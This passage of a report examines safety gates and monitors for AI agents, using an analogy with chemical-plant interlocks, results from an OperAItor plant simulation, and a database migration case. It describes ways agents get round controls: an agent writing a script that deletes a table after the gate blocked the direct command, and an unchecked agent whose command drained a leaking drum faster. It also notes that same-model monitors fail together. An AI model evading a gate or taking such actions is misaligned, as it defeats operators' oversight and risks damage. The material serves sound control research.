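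These rules are based on an analogy with the standards for plant bypasses, and experiments have not shown that they reduce losses caused by agents. The PocketOS case illustrates their purpose, since the powerful token was in effect a bypass that never expired.

### Agents running a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* combines the two fields. Its simulated plant makes acetone and has 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, which are automatic protections that the agent can't change or bypass. When equipment fails, the agent can propose actions such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed. One of five checks then determines whether the command goes ahead. The agent can make at most four proposals per decision.

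Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The next table totals the results for five combinations of language model and decision procedure. Each combination ran all 20 scenarios once with every check.

| Check on the agent's commands | Plant stops in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Valid commands only | 43 |
| Review by the same model | 46 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 38 |
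| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 32 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 36 |

A second opinion from the same model didn't reduce the number of stops. Fixed rules did best overall, with 11 fewer stops than requiring only valid commands, but the smallest model accounted for 6 of those 11. The rules also required the agent to support each command with a structured record, which may have improved its proposals. All the models were small, and with one run per scenario, some of the differences could be chance. The results therefore don't reliably rank the checks.

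They do show that refusing every command would be a bad policy, since the plant usually stopped when no agent intervened. But a command can also make things worse. When a drum was leaking, one unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, instead of 36. The interlocks limited the damage to lost production.

The simulation also paused the plant's clock while the agent and the check worked. After one pump failure, the plant would stop in about seven minutes, and in a separate test the monitor took up to two minutes to confirm that fault. With one model, decisions that included the 30-minute simulation took almost seven minutes on average. In a real plant, the answer would probably have come too late. The migration has the same constraint, so the company should include the time the gate takes when it calculates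 how long it has to act.

### Where the industrial analogy fails

An agent may look for another way to do what the gate has blocked. If the gate blocks a command to delete a table, the agent might write a script that does the same thing. Caper's message after a block tells the agent to choose something safer instead of repeating the operation in another form. The company should also count attempts by their effect, so that two different commands that would delete the same table count as two attempts at the same action. The second attempt should pause the job.

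An agent's errors also aren't independent. Suppose 2 percent of healthy batches have more than five mismatches. If these batches occur independently, a rule that pauses after three in a row will needlessly pause only about one job in 1,600. But the oldest customer records may all have addresses in an outdated format, and the agent will mishandle them in the same way. If half of these batches are followed by another, about 18 percent of jobs will pause. Shuffling the records before copying would bring the errors closer to independence. There is no similar fix when the same gate is asked three times about one command, because it may well make the same mistake each time.

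Normal behaviour is harder to define as well. *OperAItor*'s monitor learned what was normal from 3,040 samples of one plant. The migration has no comparable history, and a new model might do the same job in 200 actions or 1,000. It makes more sense to base the limits on the plan and the possible harm than on an agent's past behaviour. When the model changes, the company should test the gate again and let old exceptions expire.

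Adding another AI monitor may help less than adding another sensor, because two models may misread the same ambiguous permission, much as a common cause can disable identical sensors. The stops under same-model review are consistent with this, though *OperAItor* didn't measure how often both calls made the same error. A database count or a network rule fails for different reasons than a model does, so it is probably a better second check on the migration.

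Finally, stopping halfway may not be safe. Suppose the website runs on ten servers, and the job pauses after five have switched to the new database. At 20 orders a minute, a 30-minute pause would leave about 300 new orders in each database for somebody to reconcile. The plan should allow a pause after any complete batch, or just before or after the switch. Once the switch has started, the system should finish or reverse it before pausing. The company should rehearse both on a copy, because an untested reversal could fail when it is needed.
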